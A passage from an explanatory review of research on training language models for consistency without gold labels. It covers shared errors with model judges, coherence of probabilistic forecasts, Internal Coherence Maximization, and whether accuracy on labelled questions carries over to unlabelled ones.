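The same problem arises when a researcher uses a second model's answers in place of gold labels. Measured accuracy is too high by the share of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, and too low by the share on which only the second model is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that the models they used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models and underestimated that of stronger ones. If consistency training moved the trained model toward the second model's mistakes, its measured accuracy would rise.

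Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, so each must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, no contradiction appears. Gorbett and colleagues found that classifiers trained on both claims in each pair often made this second kind of error. Consistency training could likewise remove the contradictions that reveal a model's errors while leaving the errors in place. A fall in shared contradictions after training is therefore weak evidence that shared errors have become rarer.

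### Comparing shared errors before and after training

The effect of consistency training on agreement between models is hard to predict, even if the training only sharpens a model's existing preferences. In one example, a model gives its most common wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% and three other wrong answers 10% each. A second model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, wrong answer A 50% and wrong answer B 10%. The first model then goes through three of the full updates described earlier, with β = 1.

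| First model's favourite wrong answer | Agreement when both wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, which the second model also favours | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| One that the second model never gives | 0.14 | 0.01 |

In both cases, the first model is wrong 97% of the time after training. The second model would often repeat its mistakes in the first case but almost never in the second. To find out which case is more typical, a trainer could take these steps:

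1. Choose several reference models from different developers. Sample their answers to the held-out test set once and keep them fixed.
2. Sample answers from the starting model, the consistency-trained model and the gold-reward control under identical settings, ideally with several training runs of each kind.
3. Calculate agreement when both are wrong between each of these models and each reference model. Let p(a) and q(a) be the shares of the two models' samples that give answer a, and let g be the gold label. Then add up over all questions: Σ Σ p(a) · q(a), counting only wrong answers a, divided by Σ (1 − p(g)) · (1 − q(g)).
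4. Report the numerator as a share of all pairs of answers too. The ratio alone can rise because training fixed the easy questions, even if the models share no more wrong answers than before.
5. Measure how often the model's own wrong answers match each other. Althoubi uses Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where n is the number of wrong answers to a question and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If five of eight rollouts answer 44, two answer 8 and one answers 9, with a gold label of 8, the result is 20/30, or 0.67.
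6. Repeat steps 3 and 5 on only those questions that every version of the model still gets wrong at least twice.
7. Compare the change in the consistency-trained model with the change in the gold-reward control. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

Step 6 matters because a more accurate model leaves fewer and harder questions to compare. In one of Althoubi's comparisons, 25 problems had at least two wrong answers with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off. His finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike also held on the matched problems.

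If the model's wrong answers match each other more often after training, but don't match the reference models' wrong answers more often, the model is repeating its own mistakes, and a second model can still catch many of them. If both kinds of match increase more than in the gold-reward control, a second model has become a less reliable check. An equal increase in the control would suggest that reinforcement learning caused it, whichever reward was used.

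No published study appears to have made this comparison across models as of early December 2026, though some have measured related changes within a single model. The closest is *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), in which Khanbayov and Kurban drew each of 250 charts in eight styles, asked a vision-language model the same question about every version, and fine-tuned the model on its own majority answers. They then tested it on chart types that weren't in the training set.

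In all five runs, agreement on these charts rose and accuracy fell, with single-answer accuracy dropping by 8 to 19 points. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute this to errors becoming more concentrated on one wrong answer. They tested only one model with one fine-tuning setup, so the results don't show whether other models would make the same mistakes. Fine-tuning on 250 examples might also reduce accuracy regardless of the labels, and a run with gold labels could test this.

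*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares different ways of training a model on its own solutions. Among questions where the majority answer was wrong, it reports how often at least 75% of 16 samples gave that answer. Looking only at these questions reduces the effect of differences in accuracy. The rate varied with the training method. As agreement rose, the accuracy of majority answers increased from 60% to 89% with one method and fell from 53% to 43% with another.

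*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. In the trained versions, 68.4% of confident errors came back unchanged in repeated samples. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the trained ones. Training can therefore make a model's errors much harder to detect by sampling it again, but this was general post-training, so the result doesn't show what rewarding agreement would do.

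## Do more coherent forecasts turn out to be more accurate?

Forecasting is a good setting for this question because consistency can be measured before accuracy. Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities fit together as soon as it has answered a set of related questions. The correct answers are known only later, when the events happen or don't, so a model whose training ended before then can't have memorized them.

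The delay before questions resolve is also why people would like coherence to indicate accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built 3,000 coherence checks from questions that resolve in 2028. Nobody can score forecasts on those questions for accuracy yet, but the checks already show which models contradict themselves.

### Checking whether probabilities fit together

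Three checks cover most of the experiments below:

- **Negation.** The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1.
- **Partition.** If exactly one of several events must happen, such as a win for candidate A, for candidate B or for anyone else, their probabilities must sum to 1.
- **Monotonicity.** If one event implies another, it can't be more probable. A candidate who wins by at least 5 points has also won by at least 1 point, so the 5-point win can't have the higher probability.

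Suppose a forecaster gives an event 60% and its negation 50%. The probabilities sum to 1.10, so the negation violation is 0.10. As in the earlier rain example, a bettor can make a certain profit of 10 cents by selling the forecaster two tickets, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't.

Andrews and Sarkar divide this profit by the total face value of the tickets, here $2, to get an arbitrage profit of 0.05. They show that this number is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is the largest change in any single probability. In the example, moving both probabilities by 0.05, to 55% and 45%, removes the contradiction.

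Paleka and colleagues use a different version, in which prices change as the bettor trades. If p is the probability of the event and q that of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

profit = −2 · log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Probabilities of 60% and 50% miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, and the profit is about 0.010, roughly the threshold for counting a violation. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss by 0.10, but the profit is 0.057.

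### More coherent models tend to be more accurate

Andrews and Sarkar compared coherence with accuracy across 15 models. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. Combining the ranges in every possible way gives 14 events, and the models forecast each one in a separate conversation. In one case, a model assigned 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise", which is 3.34 points higher than the sum that coherence requires.

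Average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores, the average squared errors of the probabilities, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Yet the models' rankings on the two measures were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

The Brier scores are so close partly because nobody can predict daily stock returns well. If returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, a forecaster who gave all 14 events their exact probabilities would still score about 0.205 on average. Arbitrage profit can fall to zero even when returns are unpredictable. It also depends on the worst contradiction among the 14 probabilities, so one inconsistent probability can produce a large profit while barely changing the average squared error.

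Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models by arbitrage profit, which measures incoherence, but only 32 by Brier score, which measures accuracy. Like the earlier correlations between models, their correlation between coherence and accuracy doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Several of the models also had training data that extended past the test period. A model that had memorized the returns would be both accurate and coherent, which could strengthen the correlation.

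A model's forecasts can also become more coherent when it has learned nothing new about the stock. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the arbitrage profit available from its forecasts fell almost to zero.

Paleka and colleagues had found a weaker version of the same pattern with older models. Their overall arbitrage measure had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, were for the conditional probability check, which requires the probability of P, times the probability of Q if P happens, to equal the probability of both. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, models that did better on it tended to be slightly worse forecasters.

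### When removing a contradiction must help

A mathematical result gives reason to expect coherence to improve accuracy. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a better total score whatever happens, and that no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. This holds for the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe.

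For the Brier score, the nearest coherent forecast always works. In the example it is 55% and 45%.

| Outcome | Forecast | Squared error on the event | Squared error on its negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 60% and 50% | 0.1600 | 0.2500 | 0.410 |
| Event happens | 55% and 45% | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.405 |
| Event doesn't happen | 60% and 50% | 0.3600 | 0.2500 | 0.610 |
| Event doesn't happen | 55% and 45% | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.605 |

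The total squared error falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens, but only the total is guaranteed to fall. If the event happens, moving its forecast from 60% to 55% raises that forecast's squared error from 0.16 to 0.2025. On average, the move reduces that forecast's error only if the event's true probability is below 57.5%.

A coherent forecast can still score worse than the original. The forecaster could also have removed the contradiction by keeping the 60% and lowering the 50% to 40%. The total would then be 0.32 if the event happened but 0.72 if it didn't, which is worse than the original 0.61.

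The same arithmetic works for a whole set of questions. Let B₁ be the Brier score of the forecasts for the events, B₂ the Brier score of the forecasts for their negations, and V the average squared negation violation, (p + q − 1)². Averaging each forecast p with the value implied by its negation, 1 − q, gives

new Brier score = (B₁ + B₂)/2 − V/4

The new score is always better than the average of the two old ones if there were any violations. It is better than B₁, the score on the questions people actually asked, only if

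B₂ − B₁ < V/2

Suppose B₁ is 0.20 and V is 0.04. If B₂ is also 0.20, averaging lowers the Brier score to 0.19. If B₂ is 0.24, averaging raises it to 0.21. Averaging helps when the forecasts for the negations are at least as good as the originals, and it can hurt when they are much worse. Computing B₁ and B₂ requires labels, unlike computing V, so a forecaster can't tell in advance which case applies.

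### Removing arbitrage without using outcomes

Paleka and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For each question, their program wrote a related question, such as the negation, and asked the model for both probabilities. It then replaced the original forecast with the coherent value that a bettor would choose to maximize guaranteed profit. If the model gave 60% for a question and 50% for its negation, the new forecast for the question would be 55%.

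One round of adjustment doesn't make the forecasts fully coherent, because the program adjusts each question against a different partner. For example, a question might get 50%, a rewording of it 60%, and a rewording of that rewording 70%. After one round, the first two forecasts become about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated some adjustments on the results, up to four rounds in all.

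They also tried a check they call expected evidence. For instance, a candidate's chance of winning an election must equal the average of her chances if she wins a key state and if she loses it, weighted by how likely each result is. For this check, they used a new related question in each round.

The table shows results on the news questions. Lower is better in every column.

| Check used for the adjustment | Violation of that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
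|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then rewording | 0.036 → 0.003, 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every adjustment made forecasts more consistent on the check it targeted, but the Brier score improved in two cases and got worse in the other two. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

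Adjusting for negation removed almost 90% of the negation violations but made the model's forecasts less accurate. Most of the accuracy loss came in the first round, which raised the Brier score to 0.204. If that round worked roughly like simple averaging, the formula above implies that the forecasts for the negated questions had a Brier score of at least 0.22, much worse than the original 0.185.

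The adjustment also made the forecasts less coherent overall. For example, violations of the conditional-probability check rose from 0.062 to 0.131. The Brier score improved only in the two cases where the average violation across all ten checks fell. That might mean broad coherence is more useful than passing one check, but four versions of one small model are too few to show this. The rewording adjustment could also have improved the score just by averaging several forecasts of the same event, which reduces random error.

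### Training on coherence and outcomes together

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both measures by a wide margin. Their method has three steps:

1. For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones: the negation, a set of alternatives where possible, and a chain of stricter or looser versions. With the original, this makes about seven questions on average.
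2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions in the group, with their probabilities and reasons, and produces a new probability for each one.

The researchers trained only the smaller model. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

loss = 0.33 · Brier score + 0.33 · coherence violations + 0.34 · distance from the GPT-5.1 forecasts

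The Brier score is calculated on original questions that had already resolved, so the method trains on gold labels. The other two terms don't depend on outcomes and also cover the related questions.

The training questions had resolved before March 2026, later ones were used to choose a checkpoint, and the test set had 1,587 questions released between May and July. The smaller model came out in April, so it couldn't have seen the outcomes of the test questions. Across three training runs, squared negation error fell by 88% to 91%, and the Brier score fell by about 9%, from 0.1517 to between 0.1369 and 0.1385. Squared partition error fell by about 90% and monotonicity violations by about 83%.

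The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives to find out where the gains came from. Negative numbers are improvements on the original GPT-5.1 forecasts. The middle column combines negation and partition errors.

| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition errors | Monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No coherence term in the loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
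| No reasons, only probabilities | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecast, no training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the probabilities coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The second row isolates the effect of the coherence term. The term made the forecasts much more coherent but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The small difference in Brier score between forecasts with and without it is well within chance (p = 0.70).

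Most of the accuracy gain depended on the reasons. A model given only the probabilities, without the reasons, became almost as coherent as the full version but gained less than a third as much accuracy, even though it was trained on the same outcomes. The full method therefore probably was not mainly correcting overconfidence or underconfidence, because a model can learn that correction from probabilities alone.

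Even the related questions may not have been necessary for accuracy. Training on ten forecasts of the same question gave about the same accuracy, and the small difference between the full method and simply averaging ten forecasts could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The full method's clear advantage was that it combined this accuracy with high coherence.

### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

Paleka and colleagues adjusted probabilities by formula, with no outcomes and no access to the model's reasons. Yuan and colleagues trained on outcomes and used the reasons. The closest match to the 2024 method in their experiments is the nearest coherent forecast, which removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Telling GPT-5.1 to make its own probabilities coherent, without showing it the reasons, made them less accurate. The two papers therefore largely agree about what coherence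 achieves by itself. (The forecasters were also very different, since GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker model and had no web search.)

The averaging formula gives a further check. Yuan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1517 for GPT-5.1 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their negations, with an average squared negation violation of 0.0468. Averaging each forecast with its complement would therefore give

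(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 ≈ 0.1524

That is slightly worse than the original 0.1517. The two Brier scores differ by 0.0248, just over the V/2 limit of 0.0234. The nearest coherent forecast did better than this because it also used the alternatives and the stricter and looser versions of each question.

Using the same two probabilities, a forecaster with outcome data could have lowered the Brier score to about 0.149 by giving the original forecast 76% of the weight and the complement 24%. Any choice of weights removes the contradiction, but finding the best ones requires knowing which forecasts have been more accurate. The trained model could improve on fixed weights because it could judge from the reasons which forecast in each group to trust.

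For the original questions and their negations together, coherence alone would have helped more. The average of the two Brier scores fell from 0.1641 to 0.1393 after training. Simple averaging would have lowered it to 0.1524, almost half of the improvement, without any labels. A paper that reports accuracy over all the related questions can therefore show a sizeable gain from coherence even if the forecasts for the original questions haven't improved. Papers should report Brier scores for the original and generated questions separately, as Yuan and colleagues do.

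Yuan and colleagues didn't test a version trained for coherence without the Brier term. That version would be the closest equivalent to the label-free training in earlier sections. The penalty for moving away from the original forecasts would probably stop the model from giving 50% to everything, but it wouldn't indicate which of two contradictory forecasts to change.

### Does accuracy bring coherence?

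The run without the coherence term also suggests that training for accuracy can make forecasts more coherent. That run trained the model only on outcomes, with a penalty for moving away from its original forecasts, and roughly halved the squared negation error, from 0.0468 to 0.0223. The model saw the related questions side by side, which may have helped.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide another test. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit. The reward combined a point for a correct answer with a version of the Brier score, and did not depend on whether answers to different questions were consistent with each other.

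Both accuracy and the Brier score improved on 302 later questions. The trained model also did better on most of the coherence checks that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions resolving in 2028. The size of this improvement is unclear, because the paper gives the overall reduction in arbitrage as 44% in one place and 15% in another. However, negation violations rose by 46%, so a trainer who monitored this run using only the negation check would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

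## Does accuracy on labelled questions carry over to questions without labels?

A held-out labelled set measures a model's accuracy on questions like those in the set. If the trainer draws the set at random from the training questions, as in the protocol described earlier, it should resemble them. But someone must then be able to label every question drawn, and consistency training is most useful when nobody can. A trainer who can check answers to school mathematics but not to research problems will have labels only for the school mathematics, and the model's accuracy may rise there while it falls on the research problems.

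### How an easy labelled set can mislead

Suppose 30% of the training questions are easy and 70% are hard. On each easy question, the model's leading answer is right and starts at 60% probability. On each hard question, the leading answer is wrong and starts at 40%, while the correct answer starts at 30%. The table shows the results of applying the full updates described earlier, with β = 1.

| Full updates | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions | Accuracy, all questions | Average majority share |
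|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 37% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 33% | 86% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 31% | 94% |

A trainer with labels only for the easy questions would see measured accuracy and consistency both rise at every update, even though overall accuracy is falling. After three updates, the trainer could tell from those labels only that overall accuracy is between 29% (if every hard answer is wrong) and 99% (if every hard answer is right).

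The example is extreme because the most common answer to every hard question is wrong. A real labelled set is more misleading the more often the most common answer is wrong on unlabelled questions than on labelled ones.

### Wrong majorities and difficulty

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. They also measured the single-sample accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model at each MATH-500 difficulty level, before and after majority-vote training.

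| MATH-500 level | Before training | After majority-vote training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 69.1 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 55.0 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 48.7 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 37.2 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 24.7 |

Accuracy rose at every level, so measuring it on only the easiest problems would have correctly shown an improvement. But that measurement would have given an accuracy of 95%, while accuracy on the hardest problems was 47%. This gap was hard to predict from the starting scores, since the model did almost equally badly on levels 1 and 5 before training. Part of the early gain may have come from learning to format answers, which would help most on problems the model could already solve.

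The improvement also carried over to other competitions. Training on the MATH-500 questions raised the model's accuracy on the much harder AIME 2024 from 7.7% to 10.8%, compared with 15.8% when the model trained on the AIME questions.

Outside mathematics, majority-vote training lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6% on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Liao and colleagues then had a second program translate each solution into logical constraints, check them with a solver, and give extra votes to solutions that passed. With these weighted votes, accuracy rose to 78.5%. This method works only for questions whose solutions a program can check.

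Even training on gold labels may not carry over to questions of a different difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

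1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. On their difficulty scale, a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability, and a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier. Gains were largest on neighbouring groups and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Some models became less accurate on distant groups than they were before fine-tuning.

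*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Nearly every training method improved performance on large graph problems when the model had trained only on small ones. Reinforcement learning worked best, and the exception was ordinary fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. The type of training may therefore explain some of the disagreement. The tasks also differ, because a larger graph problem needs more steps of the same procedure, whereas a harder exam question may need knowledge the model doesn't have.

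### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues designed their method for tasks that people can't label reliably. The method, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of True and False labels that scores highest on the formula given earlier. The formula's main term, how well the model can guess each label from the others, is called mutual predictability. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

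1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of relabelling the two examples involved and looks for the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T declines during the search.

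The last step lets the search escape from a poor set of labels early on. With the settings Wen and colleagues report, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration and about a 2% chance after 1,000 iterations.

They then fine-tuned or prompted a model with the resulting labels and compared it with models given other labels for the same task. The last column uses labels from majority votes by GPT-4o, which had already been trained extensively on human feedback.

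| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to grade-school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human annotator) | 65.2% |
| Choosing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The blog-post task is the one on which human annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Their labels satisfied the only logical rule that ICM applies to this task, which is that if post A is the more likely to be by a man, post B can't be. That rule therefore couldn't have revealed that the labels were poor. ICM did about 20 points better because the model had learned patterns in men's and women's writing that the annotators missed. (The human figure comes from 100 test examples, so its 95%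 interval runs from about 50% to 70%.)

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had not learned to associate mentioning the sun with a better poem. Such a search could still find labels that fit together well but reflect some other standard of quality. High mutual predictability shows that the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes, which may not be the pattern the trainer wants.

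Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later tested simpler methods on the same tasks in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and their results make the comparison with gold labels look less impressive. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between showing it no examples and showing it many gold-labelled ones. Much of the gain on these benchmarks therefore doesn't require correct labels, perhaps because the examples show the model what kind of answer to give.

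They also found that the TruthfulQA result may depend on leaked information, because the consistency rule for that task links two answers if they share a gold label. If the model is sure that one answer is false, the rule can force the right label onto others that the model is unsure about.

When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM with the published code, the accuracy of its labels on the helpfulness task rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required gold labels. With over ten times as many training examples, training on gold labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the simpler label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%.

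### Equally accurate labels can generalize differently

Two equally accurate sets of labels can lead to models that differ in accuracy. Wen and colleagues randomly altered ICM's labels while keeping the same number correct, and models prompted with the altered labels did substantially worse.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) repeated this comparison on tasks that ask a model to predict what a particular group of people thinks. The gold label is the group's most common answer in a survey. On new questions about national opinion, the model was 71.7% accurate when prompted with ICM labels and 71.2% accurate with gold labels. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, the model's accuracy was about 8 points lower, no better than with no examples.

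The earlier experiments found that random errors do less damage than errors that follow a rule, but in those experiments random errors largely cancelled out over many rollouts. Here the model has to infer a rule from the examples in its prompt, and scattered errors make the rule harder to see. The coherent labels also followed a rule that was roughly right. If that rule had been wrong, coherent labels would probably have helped spread the mistake to new questions.

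Accuracy also changed by different amounts for different groups, which the average does not show. ICM's examples made predictions of opinion much more accurate for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions less accurate for Brazil. A trainer with survey data only from Turkey and Jordan would have had no sign of these differences. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method works least well for groups that the model's pretraining data represents poorly, which are often also the groups with the fewest labels.

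### When truth isn't the most obvious pattern

In most of these tests, truth was probably the clearest pattern for the model to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where truth was not the clearest pattern, or that were harder in other ways. They gave each method unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both, and scored the results with gold labels withheld from the methods.

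They tested prompts and probes rather than reinforcement learning. In the main prompting method, the model labels some examples, then gets those labels in the prompt for the next batch. One type of probe uses a direction in the model's internal activations along which a claim and its negation get confident, opposite scores. Another, based on principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction along which the difference between the activations for a claim and its negation varies most. The easy labelled task was comparing the sizes of numbers.

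The first challenge was a feature more noticeable than truth. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This mention lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

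The methods failed more seriously on political statements. Canavan and colleagues clearly asked in the prompt whether each statement was factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The instruction wasn't enough to make most of the methods label statements by accuracy.

The second challenge was imbalanced training data. Some methods assume similar numbers of true and false claims, but someone looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75 on AUROC, the measure of ranking described earlier. But imbalance didn't always hurt. On mathematics, probes trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as those trained on a balanced set, while those trained only on correct solutions did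 much worse.

In the third challenge, some questions had no right answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, hoping the methods would give the opinions intermediate scores. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50% if the two kinds of claim had identical score distributions and close to 100% if the opinions all scored near the middle. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%. According to their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the prompting method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels would be easy to predict from one another, but they would measure political leaning rather than correctness.

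Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies, one of which was to combine many probes in the hope that at least some tracked the truth. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning, but they didn't solve a similar problem with online comments, where the methods tended to detect toxicity even when the question was about sexual content.

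The other remedy was to add easy labelled examples. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on number comparisons detected malicious commands with an AUROC of 0.87, well above the label-free methods. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached 0.67, below the 0.75 possible without labels on a balanced training set. Easy labels can help a lot, but a trainer without labels for the hard task wouldn't know which case applied. Neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges.

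### The case that coherence helps a few labels go further

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to carry over. It treats coherence as a form of regularization, a preference for simple explanations of the labelled data over complicated ones that might fit it by chance.

The coherence measure, χ, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a complete set of answers, taken one after another. Suppose the model gives the first of three answers a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.9 given both. The joint probability is 0.36, so χ is about −1.5. Describing the answers takes −χ bits, here about 1.5, whereas three unrelated yes-or-no answers would need 3.

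Now suppose someone draws N labelled questions at random from the whole set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between accuracy on the labelled questions and accuracy on the whole set is at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

The more coherent the answers, the smaller the possible difference between their accuracy on labelled and unlabelled questions. This limit applies to every possible set of answers at once, including one that a trainer chose because it fitted the labels.

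The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. If a model gives each answer to 10,000 yes-or-no questions a probability of 99% after seeing the previous ones, the whole set of answers takes about 145 bits to describe. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the difference in accuracy could still be as large as 38 points, and lowering that limit to 10 points would take more labels than there are questions. If the answers followed no pattern, the limit would exceed 100 points and be uninformative. A random test set of 1,000 questions not used in training measures a single finished model's accuracy to within about 3 points.

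Qiu and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model used to measure coherence is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that the closest model in practice is a pretrained language model. They caution that the highest lower bound doesn't imply the best results, and they haven't compared coherence with other forms of regularization.

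The theory assumes that the order of the answers does not matter, which is only approximately true of language models. It also assumes that the pretrained model can predict the true answers fairly well; otherwise, the preference for coherence will work against them. The most important assumption here is that the labelled questions are a random sample of all the questions. This assumption fails when only easy questions have labels, and Qiu and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the unlabelled questions have little in common with the labelled ones.

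They address the worry that a set of answers might be coherent but false, as in a conspiracy theory. They reply that such answers would score poorly because they would conflict with the pretrained model's knowledge. That is plausible for well-known facts, but Canavan and colleagues' tests on political statements suggest that it is less safe to assume when the model can recognize some other pattern more easily than truth.

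Some experiments support the optimistic view. Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 grade-school problems, given its other answers. After 40 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6%, and accuracy on separate problems from roughly 30% to 40%. But accuracy in each run's best round, which typically came about halfway through, averaged 45.9%. Part of the gap between the best and final rounds is luck, since the best round is chosen for its high accuracy, but they also report that too much optimization can reduce accuracy. Their main remedy is to stop early, which again requires labels.

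In another experiment, a very small model assessed solutions to advanced mathematics problems that it couldn't understand. When it judged solutions one at a time, it gave higher probabilities to deceptive solutions than to honest ones. When the researchers instead measured how much each solution helped the model predict related ones, the honest solutions scored higher. Coherence may therefore be some evidence of truth on questions beyond a model's ability. However, GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and mistakes that arise naturally may look different.

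### Testing for the questions nobody can label

The simplest improvement is to divide the questions into groups by difficulty and label a random sample from each. If w is a group's share of all the questions and A is the model's accuracy on its labelled sample, then

estimated accuracy = Σ w · A

In the example at the start of this section, this gives 0.3 · 97% + 0.7 · 3%, or 31%. Labelling even 20 of the hard questions would have exposed the problem, because the model would have got about six right before training and about one afterwards.

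The groups should reflect what is difficult for models. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty often don't reflect this. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark, but at −0.08 on another. Their own measure requires an answer key, so it can't sort unlabelled questions. A trainer could instead use the subject, the source and the starting model's majority share, which are available for every question.

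Mahbub and colleagues found that, for underrepresented groups, labelling the questions on which a model was least certain improved its predictions more than labelling the same number of arbitrary questions. This is a good way to choose training labels when labels are very expensive, but to measure accuracy the trainer also needs to label a sample of the confident answers, where consistent errors are hardest to notice.

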